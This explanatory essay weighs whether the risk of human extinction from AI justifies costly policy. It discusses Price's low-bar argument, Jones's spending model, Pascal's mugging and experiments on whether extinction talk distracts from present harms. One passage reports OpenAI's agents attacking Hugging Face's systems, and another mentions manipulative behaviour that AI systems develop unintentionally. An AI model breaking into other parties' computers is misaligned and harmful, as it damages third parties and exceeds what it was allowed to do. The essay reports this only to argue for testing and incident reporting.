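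Some philosophers think the size of the possible loss is enough reason to act anyway. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the shuttle's rubber seals, had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had a long record of launches to work from. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

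Price suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI. This limit is hard to apply because AI has no natural unit like a flight, and one in 10 million per year would be a very different standard from one in 10 million per model. More usefully, he argues that the burden of proof is much higher for anyone who wants to set the risk of extinction aside than for someone who wants to keep it under review. Hospitals similarly admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than wasting a bed.

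### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People responded by working, travelling and shopping less, which cost the United States nearly 4% of its GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year). Jones reasons that if experts are right that AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, a similar effort to reduce it might be worthwhile.

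He admits that the comparison has many limits. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount to give up. People could also see hospitals filling in 2020, and knew that staying at home would reduce infections. With AI, they would be paying to avoid something that may never happen, using methods that may not work.

So Jones built a model. Each year people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a decade, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the danger is over. The chance that it does is

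risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could remove, *x* is the amount spent and α is how well the money works. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, money could remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. A life is worth $10 million, a figure that American agencies use when they decide on safety rules, and future generations count for nothing.

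In that case the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, roughly five times the share that the United States spends on its military. The risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Recommended spending (% of GDP a year) |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0 |
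| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. His main result is that spending at least 1% was optimal in about 65% of the runs. Spending nothing was optimal in 33%, mostly runs in which the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. A large expected loss justifies spending only if the spending reduces the risk enough. The fourth row of the table uses the same one-in-a-thousand risk as the example of eight million expected deaths, but the recommended spending is zero.

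These figures also look too large. Jones calculates that people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but income and spending in ten-year blocks, which would overvalue lives tenfold. With both in the same units, the baseline recommendation drops to zero, and 15.8% becomes the recommendation for someone who puts the risk in the next decade at 10%, roughly what Evan Hubinger of Anthropic believes, rather than 1%.

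Jones's simpler arithmetic doesn't have this problem. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the $85,000 or so that the average American produces in a year. Spread over two decades, that comes to 5% or 6% of GDP a year. But this is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much less they should pay depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and there is no more data on that than on the risk itself.

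### Pascal's mugging

Expected-loss reasoning can also go wrong when the numbers are clear. The Noema essay compares the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else.

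The problem also arises with finite payoffs. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The money in it would buy Pascal one happy day. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man can and will deliver. The offer is therefore worth 100 expected happy days to Pascal, more than the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

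Pascal can't protect himself by being more sceptical, because the mugger can always promise more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, showed in *Pascal's Mugging* how easily the mugger can enlarge a promise. In his notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more symbol gives 3^^^3, which is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A claim can become vastly larger without becoming much more complicated, so a listener who judges a claim's probability by its complexity won't lower that probability enough to offset the larger promise.

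Someone could use the same method to argue for building a fleet to defend against an alien invasion. Suppose the chance of an invasion that kills everyone is one in a billion. Counting only people alive today, the expected loss is eight deaths, so at $10 million each, removing the danger completely would be worth at most $80 million. No government could build a fleet for that. But if extinction would also prevent the lives of 10 quadrillion future people, the expected loss is 10 million lives, more than in the one-in-a-thousand example with AI. The unlimited stakes make the argument absurd. People who want to avoid the mugging can therefore leave out future generations, as Jones did in his baseline.

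Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Price's reply relies on forecasts that have no sound basis. Still, even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave a median of 0.12%, or about one in 800, for an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

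A government could ignore every probability below some cutoff, but that has odd results too. A ten-mile drive has less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, so if she ignored risks below that level, she would have no safety reason to wear a seat belt on any drive of that length, however many she took in her life. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the difficulty goes beyond expected-loss reasoning. Any theory must either let tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh everything else, or at some point reject a slightly smaller chance of success even if success would save vastly more people. They find serious problems with the first option and don't think the second is comfortable either.

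### Cheap measures and costly ones

How precise an estimate of the risk needs to be depends on the decision it is used for. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A testing programme that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by 1% of its current level would therefore pay for itself if the risk is above about 1 in 34,000. Restrictions on AI development that cost $3 trillion in lost output and halve the risk would pay for themselves only if the risk is above about 1 in 570. Someone who has no idea whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 can support the testing programme but not the restrictions.

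The objection to costly policies is about fairness as well as money. At AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Many people and small companies would lose something they rely on because of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. One reader replied that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A mild policy could easily pass the first test but fail the second because it is far too weak for a high risk.

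Another reader pointed out that to know what any policy achieves, cheap or costly, you have to know what would happen without it. Astronomers can work out where an asteroid will go if nobody interferes. We have no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Someone who forecasts a 1% risk may or may not be assuming that companies will keep trying, and a government that pays for safety research may be paying for work that companies would have done anyway.

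Price's low bar and Narayanan and Kapoor's high one conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different responses. Price argues against dismissing the danger, which mostly calls for inexpensive steps such as paying people to look for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting other people's freedom. Thorstad argues that the strength of the argument should match the amount of political interest, and he mentions an international summit, a California bill and more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute. His standard seems too demanding if it means waiting for a strong argument before paying for research into whether there is one.

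Testing and incident reporting are the measures most likely to be worthwhile on almost any view of extinction risk. Tests that reveal whether a model will break into other companies' computers are worth having even if no model will ever threaten humanity. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. A duty to share technical details of such incidents quickly might have shortened that delay, which would have helped Hugging Face whether or not AI could cause human extinction. Even Noema's essay, which opposes making extinction a global priority, supports research into manipulative behaviour that AI systems develop without anyone intending it.

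Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also says that work on today's misaligned systems might provide clues about more dangerous ones, but it recommends addressing more urgent harms first because there is "plenty of time" before AI gets near superintelligence. Part of its evidence was that AI agents were nowhere close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research work. Anthropic was rating its own product, but advice that depends on having plenty of time still needs checking more often than every fourteen months.

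Some measures against extinction do conflict with other goals. The Noema article points out that keeping models and training data secret might help prevent a rogue AI, but would make it harder for outsiders to check the models for bias and easier for a few companies to keep a monopoly. Other goals also can't support every measure. A government can justify a reporting rule by the ordinary accidents it would reveal, but to justify a step as drastic as halting AI development for years, it will probably have to argue about the extreme risks themselves.

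### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The remaining objection is that the warnings do harm even before anyone spends money on the risk. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar made this case in Noema shortly after the 2023 statement. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. If extinction becomes a priority, they argue, surveillance, biased decisions and harm to workers will get less legislation, research and attention. They add that work on these present harms doesn't get in the way of preventing extinction.

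They cite asteroids as a danger that the world has sensibly not made a major priority. But astronomers have found most of the asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. These programmes cost little by government standards and are unlikely to have hindered anyone's work on climate change.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and questions each step. For example, this talk may coincide with excitement about AI and investment in it, but ChatGPT could have caused all three. Even if the talk did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people speak only about abstract future systems and play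 down what is happening now.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophe from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between groups.

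Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. As intended, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They mostly did not lower ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which they should have done if the distraction claim were right. In the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

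One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. When they repeated the question with more people in the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

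This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines push other worries out of readers' minds, at least for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Rating scales also leave out the scarcity that worried Richards and his colleagues, because a participant can give every danger ten out of ten, while a minister with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

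The evidence about institutions is inconclusive. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports on AI from committees in 18 American states. The reports emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, which they discussed only briefly, and the risks they named only partly matched those in the research literature. Hopes for AI may therefore draw attention away from its present harms too, but the analysis doesn't show whether fear of extinction played any part.

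News coverage gives little support to the critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected more than 31,000 articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most prominent, even though the period included the 2023 statement and the headlines that followed. The collection left out articles behind paywalls, and it can't show how much more coverage present harms would have had if nobody had mentioned extinction.

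International meetings are a better example for the critics. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit in 2023 that focused on extreme risks, and officials who spent months preparing for it presumably had less time for other work. But by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that campaign on AI, found that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

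All of this predates the warnings of September 2026, which reached far more people. To find out whether those warnings drew attention or money away from work on present harms, researchers would have to compare what regulators and research funders did before and after, and estimate what they would have done without the warnings. The $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute shows why that estimate is difficult. The money was diverted only if it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and it might just as easily have gone to an unrelated cause, such as an art museum.
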